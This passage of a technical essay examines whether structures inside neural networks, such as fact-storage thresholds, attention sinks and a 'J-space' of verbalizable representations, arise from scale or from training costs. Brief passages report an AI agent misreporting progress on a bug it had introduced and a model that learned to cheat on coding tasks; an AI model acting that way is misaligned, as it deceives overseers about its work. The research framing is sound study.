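|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | steady improvement above 30% |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | about 80% accuracy at a share of 40% |

The larger model seems to have the higher threshold, but its training data also covered four times as many people, so each person appeared less often. The rows therefore don't isolate the effect of size on the threshold. Gu and colleagues saw the same kind of transition in the loss on the biographies, so exact-match scoring isn't responsible for it.

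At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero even after the researchers trained it for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography around 3,000 times. As they reduced the share from 80% to 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to one over the share. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as many steps as even an exponential curve predicted.

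### Capacity as a budget

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a way of allocating limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits of information. Let r be the share of biographies in the data and p how often each fact comes up within them. Storing one bit about the facts then lowers the total loss by rp. On web text, the loss follows a power law, C + AM^(−α), so each further bit is worth less than the one before. The facts start to pay when their value per bit matches that of web text:

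rp = (1 − r)αA M^(−(α+1)).

Below this capacity, each bit improves the model more when used for web text, so the best model stores no biographies even if it has room for all of them. Above it, the best model uses all additional capacity for biographies until it has stored them all. In theory, then, storage begins continuously but rises steeply. A model trained only on equally frequent facts has no competing use for its capacity, so the amount it stores should rise in proportion to capacity, with no threshold.

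This is a cost threshold in which the model learns a fact in place of web text it would otherwise have learned. Changing the data can also shift the critical model size. If α is 0.283, as Gu and colleagues measured on their web text, raising the share from 20% to 40% should cut it by a factor of about 2.1.

They tested the theory on facts of varying frequency. It predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the number of parameters and α+1 is 1.283. A model with ten times the parameters should then learn facts about 19 times as rare. In a training mixture with 1% biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others, the measured exponent was 1.152, which corresponds to facts about 14 times as rare. The result is good evidence for the theory because the predicted exponent came from the loss on web text, not from the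 facts themselves.

Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in public language models. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally give correct facts about less popular subjects than smaller ones could, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power law of model size. This test is much looser because it used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training text, and because the slopes differed between families.

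A model can learn more when it is given fewer facts. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the training data. Keeping a random 56% of the people, so that each came up more often, raised accuracy to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it at almost zero. In a separate experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries that listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation increased the number of facts learned about 20-fold. The summaries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies.

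Forgetting could produce some of the same results. If training on web text gradually overwrites a rare fact before the model sees it again, learning will also fail below some frequency, and dropping some of the people will also help the model learn the rest. Dong similarly explains the data floor for induction circuits as a competition between growth and decay. The allocation theory describes the best model that a given capacity allows, so it doesn't predict waiting times. But it does predict the exponent, which forgetting alone does not. Under both explanations, the model fails to learn the facts because it uses the same weights for other things.

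Gu and colleagues tested what the models could do and did not look for the facts inside the networks. They also found similar thresholds in a small reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points, which a model can't solve by storing facts about particular people. The result means that a test on a small model can mislead developers, because the small model may learn nothing from a data source that a larger one would learn a lot from.

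### A threshold in the data themselves

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tie the threshold to how densely the training data connect concepts. They trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together. A man can be tall and can walk, for example, but a telephone can't walk. These rules form a graph that links each entity, such as "man", to its valid properties, such as "tall". They generated new sentences throughout training, so sentences rarely repeated.

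Once a network had learned the grammar and the rules about word pairs, its performance on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. Lubana and colleagues call a capability emergent only if performance on several tasks improves together and, at the same point, the network learns a structure in the data that the capability depends on.

To explain the timing they turn to percolation, the theory of how networks of links join up. If someone adds links to a graph at random, they form small, separate clusters at first. At a critical density, one cluster suddenly connects a large part of the graph. For a random graph with E entities and K properties, the standard result is that this happens when the share of possible links that are present reaches

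p = 1/√(EK).

With 100 entities and 400 properties, the critical share is 0.5% of the 40,000 possible pairs, or 200 pairs. With 1,600 properties, it is 0.25% of 160,000, or 400 pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties therefore doubles the number of different pairs the data must contain.

This could matter to a learner because links support guesses about pairs it has never seen. If men and women both walk, and men can be tall, then women can probably be tall too. Below the critical density, most words have no chain of links between them, so the learner has little basis for such guesses. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicted how the point of emergence shifted when they changed the structure of the data. They based the prediction on an analogy between the graph and the network's learning and did not derive it from the equations of training, so its success is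 better evidence about when the network can learn the rules than about how it learns them.

### Which of these thresholds need a price

The percolation threshold doesn't depend on the size of the network or on any penalty, so a learner with unlimited capacity would face the same critical density. General rules become more beneficial at the threshold because they are useful for many more pairs once the links join up. Increasing the amount of data would therefore make a structure appear at a critical scale with no change in its cost. The structure still wouldn't be a by-product, since the rules lower the loss.

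The threshold for facts exists only because capacity is limited. With unlimited capacity, the best model would store even a fact that appeared once in a trillion tokens, because doing so would lower the loss slightly. The data determine how much storing each fact lowers the loss, but the best model leaves some facts out only because they compete with web text for capacity.

The effect of task diversity is harder to classify. Adding tasks reduces the benefit of memorising them, because a large enough random sample covers the possible tasks almost as well as ridge regression does. But the benefit never reaches zero, so the data alone can't explain why a network ends up with a higher training loss than it could have. The effect of weight decay suggests that a penalty on complex solutions is part of the reason, but weight decay can't be the full explanation, since the threshold also appeared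 without it. Either gradient descent itself favours simpler solutions, which would act as an implicit penalty, or the memorising solution is too hard to reach from the network's current weights.

Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite set of tasks with those of a network trained on an unlimited supply. When the finite set contained more than about 8,000 tasks, the averaged network had almost as low a training loss as the two originals. With smaller sets, its loss was much higher. The networks trained on many tasks had evidently ended up in the same valley of the loss landscape as the network with unlimited tasks, which had nothing to memorise. They may have stayed there because leaving would have added too much complexity, or because training did not lead them out, and this measurement cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

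## Structures first found in large language models

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and tasks designed to have a known solution, but researchers first found outlier features, attention sinks and the J-space in general-purpose language models. They can test whether scale produced these structures by varying scale and keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Outlier features

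Outlier features, the few activations with extreme values, make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit format has about 255 evenly spaced levels, and the largest absolute value in a list determines the spacing. If every activation lies between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. Adding one activation of 60 widens the spacing to about 0.47, so every activation smaller than about 0.24 in absolute value rounds to zero.

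In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues (2022) found that outlier features appeared abruptly as parameter count grew, but gradually when plotted against perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss per token, so it measures how well a model predicts text. Changing the horizontal axis only moves points sideways, so a jump between two models with nearly the same perplexity would appear in both plots. The gradual curve therefore suggests that the models on either side of the apparent jump also differed in how well they predicted text, which is the usual confounding of size with loss.

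*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian et al., 2023) provides a cleaner test by comparing models of equal size trained with different optimisation settings. Outliers depended on these settings, so parameter count alone doesn't produce them. This counts against the by-product account, at least if "scale" means parameter count. It doesn't decide between the other two accounts, because an optimisation setting can change the penalty on large activations, the path that training takes, or both.

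### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention without informing the prediction. A plausible use for it is to let a head output almost nothing. The softmax function turns a head's match scores into weights that add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. With 1,000 positions and equal scores, it passes on an average of everything in the text, which is mostly noise. Suppose one token has a value close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. If the head gives that token a score 10 higher than the rest, the token receives 96% of the attention, and the noise shrinks to about 4% of what it was.

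If that is why sinks form, they should disappear once the head has another way to switch off. Xiangming Gu and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replaced softmax with a rule that doesn't force the weights to add up to one, and sinks did not form. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, largely removed sinks by adding a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output.

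Neither change works by making the network smaller. Both take away the sink's benefit, since a head can now output almost nothing without one, and this is the kind of result that the cost account predicts. The by-product account would need to explain why a structure that comes with size should depend on whether attention weights add up to one. (The results don't show that size is irrelevant under ordinary softmax. A larger model could still have more heads that need switching off.)

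### A lens for unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe a set of representations inside Anthropic's Claude models that correspond to words a model is ready to produce, whether or not it produces them. They call this set the J-space. They compare it to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a small shared store that many separate processes can use.

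At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the network multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words an activation in a middle layer makes more likely, now or later in the text. They calculated how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in layer ℓ changes slightly. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian. They averaged the tables over 1,000 passages of text and over the current and later positions in each passage:

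J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then turns any activation h_ℓ into a ranked list of words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the rescaling that the network itself applies before producing its output.

The most important step is averaging the effects across texts. If a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three different texts, the average effect is 3, so the lens links that direction to the word. A push in another direction might raise the score by 6 in one text and lower it by 5 and 1 in the others. The average effect is then zero, so the lens does not link that direction to the word, despite its large effect in the first text.

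*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers and about 4 billion parameters. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lens showed "spiders" as the top word in layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The word "spider" wasn't in the prompt and isn't a sensible next word, so the model seems to have computed it as an intermediate step toward an answer.

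Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that can be made by adding up a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside it.

### Swapping one word for another

The network might not use a word that can be read from its activations. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation pointed along two J-lens vectors, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When they swapped "spider" with "ant", it answered 6.

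Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

They also built representations of concepts by other methods and split each one into the part inside the J-space and the part outside.

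| Experiment | Share of variance inside the J-space | Success when swapping the inside part | Success when swapping the outside part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change which item the model names when asked to think of, say, a sport | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Change the unspoken step in a two-step question | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the naming experiment, success meant that the new item reached the model's top five answers, and in the two-step questions, that the answer matching the new step came first. When the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect had also passed through the J-space.

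Other tasks barely depend on the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The network evidently represents the language in at least two ways, only one of which goes through the J-space.

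These experiments are good evidence that the J-space is a real structure with a particular function. But they all use fully trained networks, so they can't show why training produced it.

### Two halves of one claim

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects three responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In one, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, write that training does not explicitly promote the J-space, and that it appears because it is useful for flexible planning.

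The first half shows only that nobody designed the J-space, which is also true of induction heads, so it does not by itself support the by-product account. The second half is a claim about benefit, so it supports the cost account if usefulness for planning also lowers the loss on the training text. It is also compatible with the search account.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the modular addition circuit, gives a more specific reason in his response. He argues that if many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, it is efficient for all of them to represent it the same way, just as programs exchange data through a common interface. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other uses might not need the shared format.

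A simple count shows how this could create a threshold. Suppose p circuits produce a concept and r circuits read it. If every pair has its own format, the network needs p × r translations. With a shared format it needs only p + r, one for each circuit. If every translation has the same price, the shared format is cheaper when

(p − 1)(r − 1) > 1.

With one producer and one reader, the shared format needs two translations, while direct translation needs one. With two of each, both need four. With ten of each, the shared format needs 20 instead of 100. If larger networks contain more circuits that handle the same concept, the shared format would need fewer translations above some size, and this cost threshold would also look like an effect of scale.

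### Evidence that the format is shared

If the J-space is a shared format, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that Sonnet 4.5 gave. Gurnee and colleagues tested such swaps on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words don't match the directions the model uses for them.

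The weights show a similar pattern. In the middle layers, the small sub-networks between attention steps amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads also copied J-lens vectors between positions with unusual strength and accuracy. Removing the top 1% of such heads disrupted the contents of the J-space much more than removing random heads did, but it changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

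Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out a problem with this evidence in their response. The J-lens picks out directions that have a large average effect on the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the network too, even if the reason differs for each one. Gurnee and colleagues compared the vectors with rotated copies that kept the same angles to one another, and found no comparable set of heads for the copies. This makes it unlikely that the arrangement of the vectors explains the result, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the rotated copies were not chosen for their effect on the output.

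### What the J-space is worth to the network

The cost account holds only if the structure lowers loss on the training data. The closest measurement of this benefit comes from an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove a structure and record what gets worse. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to produce, at every position in a range of layers.

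With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. On translation, summarising and completing analogies, performance fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written text held the intermediate results.

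The ablation changed predictions far less on text like that used in pretraining than on the two-step questions. Exceptions include cases where the model had to infer something unstated about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The benefit of the J-space in pretraining may therefore come from a small share of tokens.

The size of that benefit is unknown because the comparison on ordinary text measured how often the most likely token stayed the same, not the loss. Even a measured rise in loss could overstate the benefit, because the rest of the network developed alongside the J-space and relies on it. A network trained without one might have learned another way to make the same predictions. It is also unknown how much of the network's capacity the J-space takes up. It accounts for little of the variation in the activations, but that doesn't show how many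 weights are used to read and write it, or what else those weights could have done.

### Why the format uses words

Circuits could share a format unrelated to the model's vocabulary, since any direction could represent "basketball" as long as they all used the same one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model stores concepts in a word-like format because it can act only by producing tokens, so this format reduces the translation needed later. This explanation predicts that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

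Nanda proposes that the alignment comes from how training steps add up. On any one text, training may strengthen a fairly arbitrary direction for a concept. But if each of these directions leans slightly towards the one that makes the model output the word, that shared part accumulates, while the rest tends to cancel out.

Small changes in a consistent direction add up to more than larger random changes if training lasts long enough. Suppose each training step adds 1 unit in a random direction and 0.1 units in a direction that is the same at every step. After n steps, the random changes add up to roughly √n and the consistent ones to 0.1n. The two totals are equal after 100 steps, at about 10 each. After 10,000 steps, the random total is about 100 and the consistent total is 1,000.

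The chain rule of calculus gives a reason to expect such a lean. Let w_v be the row of W_U for word v. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the score of v at position t′ changes fastest when h_ℓ,t moves along

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)ᵀ w_v.

Averaged over texts and positions, this is J_ℓᵀ w_v, the J-lens vector for v. When v comes up later in a text, training therefore tends to favour earlier activations that point along that vector. This is only a tendency, because training adjusts weights rather than activations, and the texts in which v comes up are not typical of all texts. So training never explicitly promotes the J-space, but its ordinary gradients may push towards it.

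If Nanda is right, the cost account and the by-product account each explain part of the structure. A shared format makes a concept easier to use in many places, so training favours having one. The particular format that circuits share might have no advantage over other formats.

### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant, a stage called post-training. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a post-trained model and its base model, and found that the base model already had a J-space. Training to predict text is therefore enough to produce one without post-training.

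Post-training changed the contents of the J-space. In one prompt, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain was gone. While the post-trained model was still processing that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels". Both models replied sympathetically to messages that mentioned a bereavement, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" were more prominent in the post-trained model's J-space before its reply began.

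In another test, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space of both the base and post-trained models. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's. Post-training changes the values of a model's weights but not how many there are, so parameter count can't explain these differences.

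Gurnee and colleagues also used training to change the contents of the J-space. They took unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation, computing the loss only on the reflections. They then tested the model on cases where an agent had made up a software bug and had to report its progress, without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-space. Removing the J-lens directions for these words raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25.

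So the training signal can shape what the J-space holds, even at positions where the loss didn't directly cover the model's output. But Haiku 4.5 already had a J-space when this training started, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the J-space to form.

### Other sizes and another family

A comparison of three finished Claude models comes closest to a test of size. Swapping the unspoken step in two-step questions succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models were also generally better at holding a concept in the J-space on request while copying unrelated text. These results don't isolate the effect of parameter count, because a more capable model may know more of the facts in the questions, and the swap would then succeed more often even if the J-space were the same.

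Nanda and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. The results were mixed:

- Swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction when the model had to name an item it had thought of, and instructions to hold a concept in mind had moderate success.
- The layers fell into blocks, as in Claude, but less cleanly.
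- The tests with foreign-language words and with misspellings worked.
- On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so the test gave no clear sign that the model used the step.
- The tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed.

Nanda considers the central claim replicated, and thinks that errors in the set-up or a weaker model could explain the failures. On the two-step questions, he suspects that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related for the test to separate them. The replication makes it unlikely that the J-space is peculiar to Anthropic's training. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of size, because Qwen and Claude also differ in their data, training and vocabulary.

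The lens can find only concepts that have their own token, so its results depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found one meaning "what does it mean" in the J-space when the model processed ambiguous sentences. They suspect that English-language models represent something similar, which a single-token lens would miss. When models with different vocabularies are compared, one could appear to have a richer J-space only because its vocabulary suits the lens better.

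The J-space has a fairly sharp onset across the layers of a trained network. Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude a blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it lay close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a certain proportion. This result describes how a trained model handles one ambiguous word, and it is not evidence that the J-space formed abruptly during training.

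As of July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues did not know when in pretraining the J-space forms, whether it forms gradually or abruptly, or how it changes with model size. They compared several stages of later training in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, but this showed how the contents of the J-space changed, not how it originated. Compute is probably not the main obstacle to measuring more checkpoints. The lens worked nearly as well with 10 passages of text as with 1,000, and Nanda's team built one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, although they did not check it closely.

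The J-space may also not form at a single moment. Butlin and his co-authors distinguish between a set of representations that are each widely available and a unified stream that shares the same machinery. They find strong evidence for the set but inconclusive evidence for the stream. If the J-space is only a set, each concept could join it separately, once enough circuits used that concept. The J-space would then grow smoothly during training even if each concept had its own sharp threshold.

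## Structure without learning

Induction heads, the modular addition circuit and stored facts all lower the loss, and the J-space probably does too. The strictest form of the by-product account requires a structure that forms without bringing any benefit. Evidence for such a structure could come from training on data that contain nothing to learn, or from networks whose internal weights never change.

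### Channels in a nearly uniform network

De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) argue in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* that gradient descent may create structure regardless of the data. They start with a simple layered network whose weights are small random numbers, so no node stands out. A large weight makes the weights connected to it grow faster, and these in turn speed up its growth, as in Saxe and colleagues' two-weight chain.

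They describe each node j by its connectivity r_j. This is the share of the layer's incoming weight that arrives at the node, multiplied by the share of outgoing weight that leaves it, ignoring signs. Their approximate equation for early training can be written as

dr_j/dt = r_j (c_j − Σ_i c_i √r_i)

where c_j is the node's growth rate. Since √r_i is roughly node i's share of the layer's weight, the sum is an average growth rate. Nodes above the average gain weight and nodes below it lose weight. If all the nodes are identical, nothing changes, but any small difference grows. Suppose one of ten nodes has a growth rate of 1.2 and the others have a rate of 1. If these rates stayed constant, that node would hold half of the layer's weight after about 22 units of time.

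Strong nodes connect mostly to strong nodes in the next layer, so the theory predicts a channel of heavy connections from input to output. Later in training, a narrow channel in one layer should make a narrow channel less likely in adjacent layers, so the width should alternate between narrow and wide from one layer to the next.

To test this, de Jong and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of four datasets: artificial clusters, handwritten digits, wine quality and Californian house prices. They looked for channels in ten hidden layers of about ten nodes each. The networks for the artificial clusters had only about 1,000 weights, so channels don't require a large network. In one example run, a channel was visible within the first 5 of 250 epochs. Across the datasets, nodes with strong incoming weights also had strong outgoing ones. When the researchers deleted all weights below the average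 size, fewer nodes stayed connected to the output in trained networks than in untrained ones.

The pictures in the paper make the channels look clearer than they are, because the researchers sorted the nodes by their final connectivity, which would gather the strongest nodes on one side of any network. The comparison with untrained networks doesn't have this problem. The evidence for the two-layer period is weaker. De Jong and colleagues found that an increase in width from one layer to the next tended to be followed by a decrease, and vice versa. But independent random widths would give a correlation of −0.5 between consecutive changes, because a layer that happens to be wide produces an increase before it and a decrease after it.

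There is also a simpler reason for the match between incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-weight chain, the squares of the two weights grow at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. The same holds for the total squared incoming and outgoing weights of each ReLU neuron, if training uses plain gradient descent with very small steps and no weight penalty. When all weights start near zero, a neuron that ends up with strong incoming weights must also have strong outgoing ones. When they start large, the original mismatch remains. The correlation did weaken in the experiments as the starting weights became more spread out. (The researchers trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent for which the rule is not exact.)

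This match is a good candidate for a strict by-product. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged, so matching the weights does not lower the loss. But it is a by-product of the training procedure, and nothing here suggests that it depends on scale.

It is less clear whether concentrating weight on a few nodes helps a network learn. Some networks that started with large weights reached high accuracy without a channel, so channels are not always necessary. However, networks with an accuracy below 20% had no channel either, and the main results leave out networks that did no better than the median. Channels were therefore associated with successful learning. They may have helped, or the failed networks may have had many ReLU neurons that output zero for every input, which stops their weights from changing. The results support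 the claim that channels don't depend on which task a network learns, but all four datasets had something to learn, so training with random labels would be a stricter test of whether channels need a task at all.

### Neurons that fall silent

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) ran that kind of test on a different structure. They studied the small sub-networks that process each position separately in transformers with ReLU neurons. Before training, about half of these neurons are active for a given input, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. After training, the share in T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, averaged 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in each sub-network. The training objective had no penalty on active neurons, whereas Clune and colleagues' experiment included a connection cost. Every neuron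 in the layer that Li, You and colleagues examined responded to some tokens, so most of the neurons had not stopped working.

They then trained image classifiers on data with less and less to learn. When they gave every image a random label, every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. The same was true when they kept the labels but replaced the images with random pixels. In the strictest version, both the pixels and the labels were random and no example appeared twice, so the network could not memorise them. Some middle layers then had 10% to 20% of their neurons active, still far below half.

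Yet sparsity does bring a benefit, at least at the start of training. Suppose neuron i has activation a_i and adds a_i v_i to the output, where v_i is a list of random output weights. If these weights average zero and are unrelated to one another and to the right answer y, the expected squared-error loss is

½(‖y‖² + Σ_i a_i² E‖v_i‖²).

Li and colleagues proved that, in a network with random output weights, reducing an active neuron's activation lowers the expected loss whatever the data, because every active neuron adds noise to the output. The proof covers both squared error and the usual classification loss. It applies only at the start of training, because the output weights soon come to depend on the data.

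ReLU could make this early effect last. Once a neuron's input is negative for some example, that example no longer produces a gradient that could make the neuron active again. In BERT, another language model, the average input to these neurons started near zero and quickly became negative. With tanh neurons, which output a negative value for a negative input instead of zero, the network did not become sparse.

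Nobody designed this sparsity, but training favours it to some extent, because the best prediction for random labels is the same for every image and silent neurons are one way to produce a constant output. Smaller output weights would do the same, so whether neurons fall silent instead probably depends on ReLU and on the path that training takes. Weight decay, which the image classifiers used, may also have contributed.

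When Li and colleagues widened T5 and kept everything else fixed, the percentage of active neurons fell but their number rose, so the effect of size depends on which is measured. Deeper models were also sparser, with less than 1% of neurons active in many middle layers of a 32-layer model. Sparsity appeared in models of every size they tested, so these results show it strengthening gradually rather than emerging at a critical size.

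Counting zeros measures sparsity directly, and the 50% starting level rules out ReLU alone as the cause of the result. The few active neurons also account for nearly all of the network's accuracy. Allowing only the 128 strongest neurons in each sub-network to be active hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test (74.83% compared with 74.85%). When 80% of the training labels were wrong, this limit raised accuracy from 25% to 31%. Sparsity can therefore help when labels are wrong, but this doesn't explain why it forms, since the original networks also became sparse on correct labels.

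### Circuits from frozen random weights

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) kept a task to learn but prevented most of the learning. They froze the internal weights of two-layer transformers at their random starting values. Training could change only the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token and position at the input, and the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. The table gives the median accuracy over ten seeds, where width is the number of values that represent each position.

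| Task | Frozen, width 1,024 | Frozen, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker earlier in the input | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The embeddings can't have solved modular addition by themselves. Each number has the same embedding whatever it is added to, so the frozen layers had to combine the two numbers. The trained embeddings placed the numbers on circles, and further measurements suggested that the network used the same trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had found. On the marker task, the frozen attention heads behaved much like an induction circuit. A random head compares positions in a fixed but arbitrary way, and training can produce embeddings for which that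 comparison picks out the right position.

Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. Training steers the activations into a few directions in which the random layers already compute something useful. To test its limits, they trained frozen transformers to imitate other small random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 to 32, even though the frozen networks were much wider. The method seems to work only for computations that need few dimensions.

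These results come closer than most to showing that structure comes with size. A wider network contains more random computations, and training doesn't have to form them, since their weights never change. But they lower the loss only when training finds embeddings that use them, and training moves toward those embeddings because they lower the loss. Which of the available computations the network uses therefore depends on their effect on the loss. The results also fit the search account, in which a larger network is more likely to contain something close to the right circuit.

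Networks with frozen random weights perform much worse than fully trained ones when they have to store a lot. In memorising arbitrary associations, a frozen network of width 128 got 4.5% right, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a frozen network of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64 and produced mostly grammatical but incoherent text. Fully trained networks reached 1.35, and a fully trained network of width 32 roughly matched the frozen one.

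The structure in the algorithmic tasks clearly helps the network solve them, since perfect accuracy on pairs of numbers it never saw can't be a measurement artefact. The attention patterns call for more caution, because a head can act like part of an induction circuit even if training never changed its weights. It is an open question whether ordinary training refines such accidental circuits or builds new ones.

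### Readable features in random networks

Measuring tools can also detect structure that the network doesn't use. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction has a strength, called a latent, and most latents are zero for any one token. If the model stores many features in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis says, the latents may separate them. Researchers then often ask another language model to describe what each latent responds to, and score how well the description predicts where the latent is active.

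Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control for this tool in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. Their autoencoders had 64 latents for each number in the activation, and allowed 32 latents to be active at once.

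In the largest model, the descriptions for the randomised versions scored about as well as those for the trained version. But scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the tool was evidently detecting something that the network did not have to learn.

It may have been detecting the structure of text. Suppose z is a long list of features that are mostly zero, such as which rare word is present, and the embedding is x = Dz for some matrix D. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

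Wx = (WD)z.

The same sparse features remain, but along different directions, and an autoencoder may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with ReLU neurons can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

These features don't help the random models predict text, which they do very badly. A test that intervenes on the model, like the word swaps in the J-space, is less vulnerable to this problem because a random network has no sensible answer to change. The latents also differed in the range of tokens they responded to. In trained models, the range was wider in later layers, as we would expect from more abstract features, while in the random models most latents seemed to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. So the result doesn't mean that autoencoders find nothing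 real in trained models, as Heap and colleagues note.

Scores rose with model size in the randomised versions as well as the trained one, and the gap between trained and randomised scores was wider in small models than in large ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. A researcher who plotted these scores against parameter count could therefore find that interpretable structure "emerges with scale" in networks that had never been trained.

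## Designing an experiment that separates the accounts

Most of the experiments so far varied one or two of four factors at a time: network size, the penalty on the weights, the data and the seed. Their results often fit more than one account, because another factor also changed or was never varied. An experiment that varied all four independently would rule out more. The predictions for the design proposed below are calculations, not findings.

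### The grid

The experiment would study the induction circuit, since researchers know its parts and what it does. Most of the training data would be background text from a random process in which only the current token helps to predict the next one. The rest would be passages of tokens drawn at random from a set of 64. When such a passage appears a second time, a network can predict nearly every token in it if it has an induction circuit, but otherwise can do no better than chance.

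Four settings vary:

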